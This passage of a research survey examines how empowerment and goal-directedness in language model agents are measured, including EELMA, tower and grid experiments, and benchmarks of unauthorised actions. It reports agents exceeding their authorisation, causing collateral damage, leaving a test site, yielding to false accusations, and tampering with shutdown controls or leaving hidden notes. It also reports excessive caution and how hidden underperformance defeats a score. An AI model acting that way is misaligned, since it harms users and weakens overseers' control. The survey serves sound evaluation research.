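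The EELMA paper also describes the estimate as a lower bound on the true value, which is not quite right. Each of the two scores gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not necessarily a lower bound. In one of the paper's tests, EELMA's average estimate was 0.149 bits, slightly above the true average of 0.134.

### Checks against exact counts

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two games small enough that they could calculate effective empowerment by counting how often each action led to each later state. They treated these values as the truth when checking EELMA's estimates. In the first game, GPT-4o-mini had to reach a randomly chosen square on a 25-square grid with four boxes on it. The second was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet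 played with four disks, which have 81 possible arrangements, and had to get from one random arrangement to another.

The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counted values for individual states was between 0.80 and 0.94. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put things in the same order, and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) The scores also made sense. An agent shut in by immovable boxes could only step back and forth between two squares, and its empowerment was very low. Empowerment was higher when there was a way out, and higher still when the agent could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, arrangements with the disks spread over several rods scored higher than those with all the disks on one rod. Legal moves scored significantly higher than illegal ones, which change nothing.

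For the games, the researchers could also calculate the maximum empowerment, using a standard algorithm for computing channel capacity. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further behind this maximum, and so did their rewards. Adding disks doesn't change the rules of the puzzle, so a player who understood the rules should have kept more of the available control.

The estimates depend on the choice of text embedding model. In a version of the grid game with reworded descriptions, the typical error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits across three embedding models, and the smallest model did best. Using an embedding model without further training roughly doubled the error compared with lightly adjusting the model to the game. Heavier adjustment made the training collapse.

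Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge empowerment directly from a definition and a summary of what happened in each state. They report that the model overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25. But their prompt asked for a rating from 0 to 10, and they compared the ratings with values in bits, so much of the gap may be due to the different scales.

### Paraphrased states

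EELMA's main advantage over counting should be that it handles varied wording, since a program that counts exact matches treats every rewording as a new state. To test this, Song and colleagues told a small language model to reword every description in both games as creatively as possible.

According to the main text, EELMA passed the test on a reworded Tower of Hanoi. Its typical error was 0.127 bits, lower than the 0.158 bits it had with the original wording, whereas counting had an error of 0.438 bits. The researchers call EELMA's estimates reliable and robust.

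Their appendix reports different results. The true average for the Tower of Hanoi was 0.295 bits, and EELMA estimated 0.223 from the original wording but only 0.025 from the paraphrases. The counting method gave 0.082 on the paraphrases, which is closer but still far too low. The typical error can't be 0.127 bits if the average is wrong by 0.27, unless the researchers weighted the states differently in the two calculations. They concede in the appendix that EELMA only partly handles the problem and gets much worse on the Tower of Hanoi.

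The grid game results have no such conflict. EELMA's average estimate was 0.149 bits with the original wording and 0.155 with the paraphrases, while the estimate from counting fell from 0.134 to 0.011.

The paraphrases caused some of the drop. One describes four stacked disks as "the sequence 'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'", and no estimator can recover an arrangement that the wording has garbled. A real log would seldom be so strange, but it might well leave things out. The Tower of Hanoi result shows that the score can fall by nine tenths without any change in the agent's behavior.

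### Reasoning, memory and model size

Song and colleagues next tested how changes to the agents affected their effective empowerment. Removing the instruction to reason in writing before each move had the largest effect. Effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell too. Letting the agent see its previous three steps, instead of none, raised its effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 models. Across these variations, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward.

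In both games, the goals vary from run to run and many possible moves do nothing. These features let a competent mouse outscore a random one in the corridor. In the grid game, the goal appears in the instructions, while the observations list only the positions of the agent and the boxes, much like a log that omits the cheese. An agent that reasons will go to different places for different goals, and its moves will show where it is heading. One that doesn't reason probably wastes many moves against walls and boxes. These results therefore support EELMA as a measure of capability under those conditions, and an overseer would have to check whether the conditions hold for an agent at work.

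### Web and customer-service tasks

WebArena is a set of working copies of websites on which researchers test agents. Song and colleagues used four of them: a code-hosting site (GitLab), a discussion forum (Reddit), an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. The agents were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. One task was to find the price range of a certain photo printer. WebArena doesn't have enough tasks to train EELMA, so the researchers had a language model write more, but left out the generated tasks when they calculated rewards.

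The reported correlations between empowerment and reward are 0.83 to 0.94 on every site except the shop. The symbol used for them normally means a rank correlation, but a rank correlation over four models can only be a multiple of 0.2, and over three it can only be ±0.5 or ±1. The published figures match ordinary linear correlations over three points per site, one each for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3. The rank correlations over those points are 0.5 for GitLab and Reddit and 1 for the administration pages. GPT-4o ranks first on both measures on all three sites, but the order of the other two models differs between the measures on GitLab and Reddit.

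With only three points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.83, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

"Reward" here also differs from success because it is discounted, so a success counts for less the more steps it took. The table gives each model's plain success rate, followed by its effective empowerment in bits.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
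|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.51 | 12%, 0.38 |
| Reddit | 5%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.71 | 17%, 0.39 |
| Shop | 16%, 0.50 | 13%, 0.69 | 15%, 0.55 |
| Shop administration | 9%, 0.36 | 15%, 0.46 | 17%, 0.36 |

On Reddit, o3 completed 18 of its 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106. That difference could be luck, but GPT-4o's empowerment was nearly twice as high. GPT-4o-mini completed only 5 tasks but had slightly higher empowerment than o3. Over all four sites, o3 completed 99 tasks and GPT-4o completed 92, but o3 had lower empowerment on every site. On the shopping site, ranking the models by empowerment gives the reverse of ranking them by success.

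Song and colleagues point out that o3 was slow, averaging about 20 steps in its successful runs on Reddit, against 14 for GPT-4o. Effective empowerment is an average over single actions, so an agent that needs more clicks to get to the same place may well score lower on each of them. This matters to an employer who wants work done quickly. But an overseer worried about what an agent can bring about would usually care more about whether it succeeds at all, and for that purpose the score ranks o3 too low. For the shop, the researchers suggest that the hard part was reasoning about prices, so agents that could already reach the right pages gained nothing from more control.

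EELMA was also tested on τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers by calling software tools. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On airline tasks, where the models succeeded 28–34% of the time, both reward and empowerment rose with model size, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment.

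### Comparison with simple measures of variety

Measuring how varied an agent's behaviour is doesn't require training a neural network, so EELMA has to predict success better than such measures do to justify the extra work. Song and colleagues compared it with five of them, pooling all the sites and models. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with discounted reward. Visitation entropy is the uncertainty about which state the agent will visit, and the unique-state ratio is the share of the agent's states that are distinct.

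| Measure | τ-bench (6 points) | WebArena (16 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Unique-state ratio | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Length of run | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

Each point is one model on one site or in one type of task. Empowerment has the highest positive correlation in both columns, and no other measure does well in both. The variety of an agent's actions is a bad guide to its ability, at least here, because the weaker models on τ-bench made more varied tool calls than the stronger ones.

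Still, the evidence for empowerment is weak. If empowerment had no connection with reward, a correlation as strong as 0.39 over 16 points would occur about one time in seven, as would one of 0.71 over six points. On τ-bench, low visitation entropy predicted reward exactly as well as high empowerment did. The pooled τ-bench correlation is also weak evidence about the models, because empowerment rose with reward in the airline tasks and fell with it in the retail tasks. The overall correlation must therefore come mainly from the airline runs having higher values of both.

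### High scores for the wrong reasons

Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks, but its empowerment score was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues found that it had left the test site in 43 of 106 runs, most often for the real Reddit. It then visited a variety of pages unrelated to its task, and that variety raised its empowerment score. They call leaving the test site "jailbreaking", though they also attribute it to confusion between the real site and the copy.

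An overseer would want to know that Qwen had left its test environment, but could not have learned this from EELMA's score alone, because the score was no higher than those of models that mostly stayed inside. The researchers noticed because Qwen's empowerment did not match its reward, a mismatch they could see only because they had set the tasks.

The retail tasks had a different problem. The small models made many different calls to tools that didn't exist, and the software returned many different error messages. Each call predicted its own error message, so the mutual information between actions and later states was high. Cannell had anticipated a similar problem with his example of a command that echoes whatever the agent types.

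Both failures come from how EELMA defines the state. In WebArena, the state is the page the agent sees, so a click that opens a sales report can count as much as one that deletes a product. One remedy is to choose which parts of the world count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek states of high empowerment. They warn that such agents may score well by disturbing things that they can control but that don't matter, so in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they measured empowerment only over what the agent was carrying. The agents learned to make tools, and to build houses at night when enemies appeared. In an office, the equivalent might be to count only changes to accounts, files and permissions. Empowerment would still need no list of goals, but the overseer would have to list in advance the variables where trouble might appear.

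Even with well-chosen variables, an empowerment score does not measure success. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that relabelling can leave mutual information unchanged while the success rate falls to zero. For example, an agent that opened the customer list when asked for orders, and the orders when asked for customers, would have the same empowerment as an agent that got both right. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly argues that the information-theoretic measure has no clear meaning in terms of the ability to attain goals, and replaces it with a measure of power based directly on goals.

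### The login case

The case study on power-seeking used the shop's administration pages, where agents normally start already logged in. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login, so the agent had to find and enter a username and password before it could do its task. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step, but in none of the 20 runs without that memory. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

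Song and colleagues then looked at EELMA's score for each time GPT-4o typed a username or password. Correct entries averaged 0.268 bits and incorrect ones −0.094, after scores were first averaged within each run. The difference is statistically significant, although EELMA was given no information about which entries were correct or what a login is. The researchers suggest that empowerment could therefore help overseers detect when an agent gains administrator privileges or enters a restricted area, without having to list such events beforehand.

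But this access was expected, because the agent could not do its job without logging in. The paper describes the credentials as being on a hidden page, yet the standard instructions it prints for its web agents give that page's address and mention that it holds credentials. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would log in every time and get the same high score for it as a model that had stolen the password.

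EELMA detected that entering the correct password changes what happens next. The agent goes on to the administration pages after a correct password and stays where it was after a wrong one. This is a useful finding about the website. Learning about the agent's tendencies would have required tasks that it could finish without logging in, with the password still within reach, to see whether it logged in anyway.

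Even as a detector of access, the score gave odd results. Counting every entry separately, correct usernames averaged 0.448 bits and correct passwords only 0.210, although a username alone doesn't give access. Incorrect usernames averaged 0.170, but there were only 22 of them, too few to establish a difference from the correct ones. Only passwords showed a clear gap between correct and incorrect entries, which Song and colleagues explain by noting that the password decides whether the agent gets in. That explains the gap, but not why correct usernames scored higher than correct passwords. Perhaps typing the correct username was a sign that the agent had found the credentials and would soon log in.

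An overseer would also need to know how often ordinary actions score as high as a login, but the case study compares correct login entries only with incorrect ones. On the unmodified administration pages, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits over all its actions, which is higher than the average of 0.37 bits for a correct login entry (counting every entry separately). The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of runs. Still, an alarm set to go off at successful logins might also go off at many routine clicks.

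Song and colleagues caution that "high empowerment does not necessarily mean that the agent is power-seeking". They recommend using the score for preliminary screening, alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks. They also note that it misses indirect influence, such as changing what other agents believe or decide. If an agent talked an employee into logging in on its behalf, its score might hardly change.

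### Later work

The models in these experiments are now old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and o3 from early 2025. None of the three OpenAI models completed more than 17% of its tasks on any WebArena site. Song and colleagues found that the empowerment score stops tracking capability when every model fails nearly all of its tasks. Nobody has yet shown how the score behaves for agents that complete most of their tasks. Such agents may be more predictable, which can lower the score.

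No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments on language model agents, though collecting the data would not be much of an obstacle. Training EELMA added only about 5% to the cost of running the WebArena agents, and the estimates stabilized with about half of the runs.

The closest thing to a replication is in robotics. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, adapted EELMA's pair of scores to simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" in a maze, and used it for comparison with a method of their own. They found its estimates reasonable but noisy, and able to capture only the broader trends. Three other methods that they adapted did worse. They had no exact values to compare with, so they judged by eye whether empowerment was high at junctions and low in dead ends. Their own method estimates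 the maximum empowerment instead, and they warn that effective empowerment can be a very weak guide to it. (The team isn't wholly independent either, since Vivek Myers helped develop the method that EELMA is based on.)

Other researchers have proposed grading the agency of AI systems by their empowerment. *Active Inference* (2026) describes a simulated agent that can go left, go right or look at a cue. Before it has seen the cue, it can't distinguish the result of going left from that of going right, so it has only two distinguishable options and counts as having intermediate agency. Once it has seen the cue, every action leads to a different state and its agency is at the maximum. This toy example shows that an agent can become more empowered just by learning something, an effect hidden in EELMA's averages.

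In newer work with language models, developers have mostly applied the measure to people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, also presented at ICML in 2026, introduces a method that tunes an assistant to increase its user's empowerment, so that it leaves important decisions to the user instead of finishing everything itself. The method learns from examples of human writing, and nobody has to specify what the user wants.

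## Experiments on goal-directedness in language models

EELMA scores an agent without reference to its goal. Other researchers have started from the opposite end, giving a language model a goal and measuring how well it pursues it. To separate effort from skill, Everitt and colleagues compare a model's result with the best it could have achieved with the skills it has:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best with the agent's own abilities − random)

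Each term is an average total reward on the task, and "random" is the reward of an agent that picks its actions by chance. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, 0 if it does only as well as chance, and below 0 if it does worse.

A mouse that picks a side at random gets the cheese half the time. If a mouse gets it 80% of the time but could always get it, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If it has a poor sense of smell and 80% is the best it can do, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. Its MEG for the cheese is 0.28 bits in both cases, because MEG doesn't depend on how well the mouse could have done.

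### Building towers

Everitt and colleagues split larger tasks into parts and tested the parts separately to find out what each model could do. The models worked in a text version of Blocksworld, a toy world where an agent stacks blocks. Each run had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the typical error falls from 0.8 cm with one measurement to 0.4 cm with the average of four.

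In a separate test, the model only had to state the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The builder's average tower height over 10,000 runs was their estimate of the best the model could do. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Two blocks picked at random make a 16 cm tower on average. If the simulated builder averages 17.5 cm and the model's real towers average 17 cm, the model scores (17 − 16)/(17.5 − 16), or 0.67.

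There were three other tasks. In the first, the model knew the heights of the blocks and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia extracts sometimes interrupted the work. The third was the same as the second, except that the model also had to measure the blocks.

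Everitt and colleagues tested eight models available in early 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially in tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two made full use of theirs. Every model took too few measurements in the larger tasks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so.

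The score separated effort from results. No model built equal towers perfectly when its actions were unreliable, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as expected from their separate tests. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when they had nothing else to do, but they did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower.

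Models also tend to do worse in long conversations, which might have explained the shortfall. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so conversation length was not the whole explanation.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. All except the Gemini models also kept this order in a test of persistence, in which a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model itself. They add that establishing this would take hundreds of tasks in many domains, but all of their tasks involved blocks.

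Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when its instructions included "really go for it", and worse ones when it was told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the simulated builder. The experiment covered only one model and one task.

The method's weak point is its assumption that a model performs as well as it can on the small tests used to estimate its ability. If the model underperforms on those tests too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its goal-directedness score will be too high. For example, an accounts agent that could match every invoice but matches only 60%, both in a practice test and at work, would appear to be using its full ability. An overseer who suspects an agent of hiding its abilities therefore can't rely on this score.

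A low score is also ambiguous, because developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either aim would compete with careful measuring. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

### Finding a way through a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested for one kind of competing attraction by placing it in the agent's path. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used a standard search program to find the shortest routes and measured the share of the model's moves that followed one. The share was 97% on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Walls affected its accuracy more than grid size did. The model made no wrong moves in open grids, but a third of its moves were wrong in the densest mazes.

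The researchers then rotated and mirrored the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which suggests that it wasn't relying on simple habits such as a preference for moving left.

In another version, the model had to pick up a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. After the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The 75% figure is less striking because only about 3% of the moves were wrong, and a random step in open space has up to a 50% chance of bringing the agent closer to any given square. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 67% of runs.

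Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Going to the key could be a habit or something more like a goal. In psychology, a habit is behaviour that is relatively insensitive to the value of its outcome, so one could test this by telling the model that picking up the key ends the run in failure and seeing whether it still goes to it.

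Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's wrong moves came from a wrong picture of the grid. They trained *probes*, small programs that predict what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The better kind identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the probe's map had been the real one. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

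This evidence is suggestive at best. Some wrong moves will look right on any inaccurate map by chance. The real map also matched the model's moves better overall, with about 87% of all moves right on the real map and 82.5% right on the decoded one. Directly altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the alteration covered every layer at once.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes three failures that an inaccurate map can't explain. In each, the same model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it. The model's written reasoning strongly affected its moves. When the researchers replaced it with part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move that matched the substituted text a probability of 60–67%, and the original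 move 13–17%. Editing the model's internal activity to produce a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random edit of the same size.

Okcu and colleagues took a step towards inferring a language model's goal from its behaviour. From 3,194 decisions on a single grid, they estimated how much the model seemed to value each position, assuming that it followed the Boltzmann rule. On decisions left out of the fitting, these values predicted the model's move 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. When the model had to choose without reasoning first, the figure was only 29%. The grid was small and had one goal, which the model had been told.

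### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Agents in real jobs have to keep to a goal for much longer, while other people push them towards something else. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced a stock-trading simulation of this situation, and Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used it to test newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. The agent was instructed to maximise profit, but it received news and messages from stakeholders urging it to cut emissions. Drift was, in effect, the share of the money held in stocks that didn't serve the agent's assigned goal.

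Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted away from its goal. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, hardly drifted. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

Some of the apparent drift came from misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that the budget included stocks it already held. The other models improved little or not at all with the clearer wording. These results complicate the suggestion that goal-directedness is a property of the model, since a model that was reliable with a clean record could become unreliable when given another agent's. An overseer who replaces a misbehaving agent would do well to withhold the old agent's log from the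 replacement.

### Other measures applied to language models

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had earlier tried to classify policies without naming a goal. Their score is a ratio:

G = P(policy | optimised for a random reward) / P(policy | chosen at random)

One measure of goal-directedness gives a policy a high score if the policy appears to have been optimised for some goal. In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for a classifier trained to estimate this score was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Optimised policies did so less often.

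Xu and Rivera trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, grading some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on a single random token per passage. They treated the second method as similar to training with a rare, distant reward. A classifier could tell the two kinds of copy apart from their internal activity, even after training on a different set of maths problems. But less feedback would not obviously make a copy more goal-directed, and the classifier may have detected only how much feedback each copy received.

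Nobody appears to have published an application of MEG to a language model in 2025 or 2026. The method of Okcu and colleagues is closely related, since it also fits a Boltzmann policy to choices, but it uses the model's internal activity and doesn't produce a MEG score.

There also appears to be no application of the adaptation test from those years, though there is an earlier application of a similar test. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) say that a model intended an outcome if its answer changes once that outcome is guaranteed. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model says to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, a model that was trying to get one there should give different advice, such as taking aspirin. The equivalent test for the mouse would be to give it the cheese and see whether it still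 runs down the corridor.

Ward and colleagues ran the test with multiple-choice questions. A model passed if it chose a helpful answer and then switched to another helpful answer when told that the first outcome had already happened. The largest models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus, passed nearly every time. Other questions offered unethical ways to achieve a user's goal, such as spreading rumours about a manager to get the manager's job. On these, the Claude models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

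People also normally stop giving advice once someone has followed it, so a model could pass the test by imitating its training text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, raise this problem for studies that describe chatbots as anxious or addicted. None of the 43 studies they audited had ruled it out. They suggest asking models from other developers to forecast the result. If the forecasts are right, the experiment can't distinguish the supposed state from a continuation of familiar text. The heart attack example would probably fail this check.

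Measures of influence between language model agents are more common, but they are meant to explain or protect a group of agents, not to find goals. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a test that forces one agent to give a manipulated answer and checks whether the group's final answer changes. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead blocks the messages from one agent to another, runs the group again, and compares the scores. Both methods measure causal influence because they intervene on the group.

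*CASPIAN* (2026), a system for tracing attacks that spread from agent to agent, uses *transfer entropy*. This measures how much one agent's past activity helps predict another agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. The paper calls this "causal influence" but defines it as predictive dependence. Two agents that react to the same email at different speeds could therefore appear to influence each other.

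### When nobody has supplied the goal

The tower, grid and trading experiments all supply the goal in advance and measure pursuit of it, so they can't be expected to discover a hidden goal. A model with a second goal that never interferes with stacking blocks would get the same score as a model without one. An experimenter might look for another goal by placing a temptation off the best route, as with the useless key, but would have to guess what would tempt the agent.

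An overseer who can't guess an agent's goal has to infer it from behaviour. Predicting the choices of an agent in a new situation when its goal is already known should be easier, but Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved limits on this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent chooses what is best according to its internal model of cause and effect, and that this model is correct about the effects of its choices in the familiar environment.

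In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Under the example's equations, A works for 40% of the usual patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. One account of how the body works implies that A would help 20% of these patients and B 80%. Another account, which fits all the existing results equally well, implies that A would help 80% and B 40%. The AI will prescribe B if it has learned the first account and A if it has learned the second, but its behavior so far doesn't show which one it has learned.

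Sometimes an overseer can rule out a choice. In a simple case like this one, it is certain that the AI won't prescribe A if

P_B(level, success) + P_A(level, failure) > 1

The first term is the share of all patients given B who already had that blood pressure and recovered. The second is the share of all patients given A who already had it and didn't recover. Neither can exceed the share of patients with that blood pressure, which is 0.4 in the example. The sum is therefore at most 0.8, and the overseer couldn't rule out A even if B had cured everyone and A had cured no one. The overseer can get a guarantee only if the new condition was already present in more than half the cases.

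Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the agent's past behaviour rules out none of them if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed and nobody knows how.

Hidden goals make prediction harder still. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, which differs from the hospital's. If the overseer doesn't know how the two are related, the AI's past behaviour again guarantees nothing about what it will do in new conditions. If the AI's idea of health agrees with the hospital's in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is in fact healthy, the overseer can work out that, by the AI's own measure, A could be better than B by at most 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.4 if the goals were identical. But an overseer looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know how closely it matched the hospital's.

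These worst-case results don't imply that predictions usually fail. An overseer who assumes that agents learn simple goals and simple models of the world may predict them well, but the overseer's confidence then depends on that assumption as well as the data. The proofs also don't rule out learning more from experiments. In the medical example, the hospital could give the AI supervised experience with a few patients who take the other drug and see which treatment it comes to prefer.

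## Benchmarks that count unauthorised changes and instrumental acts

Several research groups have built benchmarks that count what an agent does beyond its assigned job, instead of trying to infer its goal. Some count changes the user didn't authorise, while others count *instrumental* acts, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which would be useful for many goals.

### Changes the user did not authorise

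*Task Success Is Not Enough* defines collateral damage as changes the user did not authorise, and introduces a benchmark, SABench, to count them. Each of its 201 tasks gives an agent a request, such as "reply to the customer's complaint", and a simulated office with email, a calendar and a ticket system (a list of problems that staff are working on). The designers list in advance every change that the request permits, specifying the tool, the action, the message or event, and the fields the agent may alter. The only unlisted change they allow is marking a message as read while doing something else with it, such as replying.

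After each run, a program extracts all the changes the agent succeeded in making and repeats them in order on a copy of the original office. The result shows whether the agent met the goal. The program then checks each change against the list, without needing a person or language model to interpret what the agent did. In one task, the user asked only for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models met the goal but caused collateral damage by also commenting on a ticket about the same complaint.

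Every task contains one of four traps. The request may fit two messages or events. Another item may look like the right target. A change may have knock-on effects, such as sending new invitations to outside guests. Or, as with the ticket, a related record may lead the agent to do more than the user asked.

Each of the 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried every task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% caused damage.

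The last figure is misleading because it includes 45 ambiguous tasks in which the agent should ask what the user means before changing anything. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts every run as a success. The ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 252 "successful" runs that caused damage. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) caused damage.

Success rates don't predict how often a model causes damage. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 caused damage in 7.5% and DeepSeek in 23.9%. Across all models, the damage rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Gemini's low rate partly reflects excessive caution. On unambiguous tasks, it asked a question instead of acting in 17.3% of runs, more than any other model. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, report a similar result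 in simulated email, chat and document services. Their top five models succeeded on 53–63% of tasks and took unsafe actions at rates of 7–23%, and the models ranked differently on success and safety.

### Carelessness, helpfulness or a goal

Most of the damage in SABench looks like carelessness. On the unambiguous tasks, agents caused damage in 85 of 239 failed runs (36%), compared with 4.1% of successful runs. If agents had been making unauthorised changes to complete the tasks, we would expect more of them in successful runs. Replying to the wrong email, for example, counts as both a failed task and an unauthorised change.

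The results on the ambiguous tasks support the same conclusion. The models were instructed to ask a question if the request was ambiguous, but they guessed in 38.8% of runs. They guessed in 76% of runs when the target was part of an email thread, a recurring series or a similar structure, and in 11% when it stood alone. If the models simply preferred acting to asking, they would probably have guessed about as often in both cases, so it seems more likely that they often didn't notice the ambiguity.

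Overreach, such as the comment on the ticket, is the kind of unauthorised change most likely to reflect a goal. The agent might be trying to deal with the whole complaint and not just the reply, as a conscientious human assistant might. One could test this by rerunning the task with a ticket that already contains the information and checking whether the agent still comments, but SABench has no such pairs of tasks. Its traps also don't offer the agent extra resources or freedom from oversight, so a high score isn't evidence of power-seeking.

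Agents may also do damage because someone pushed them to. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents complete work correctly or take over correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later fault. The agents had evidence supporting the work but no way to disprove the accusation, so they should have left the work alone and asked for more information. The worst of the 14 models damaged the work in 60% of runs. A count of harmful changes doesn't distinguish agents that give in to an accuser, as these did, from agents that want to do harm.

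Agents seem to exceed their authorisation more often when it helps them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting forbidden one. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email could search a manager's mailbox for extra material. Unlike SABench, this benchmark counts forbidden reading even when the agent changes nothing. The models that completed at least 90% of their tasks exceeded their authorisation in 43–61% of runs. The model that exceeded it least often, in 3% of runs, completed only 27% of its tasks. Exceeding authorisation was usually unnecessary, since on 86% of tasks at least one run succeeded without it.

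These rates are much higher than an employer should expect, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs included a forbidden step. They call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The benchmark also doesn't show that agents took forbidden steps because those steps were useful, which would require offering the same step both when it was useful and when it wasn't.

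### Making the shortcut useless

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents on seven tasks at a computer terminal, set in small simulated workplaces with their own files, policies and tools. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The official procedure is to reduce usage and request an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to interfere with the controls that are about to shut down a machine the agent is using, or to leave hidden notes for the agent's future sessions. A program checks the state of the workplace to see whether the agent finished the task and whether it took the shortcut.

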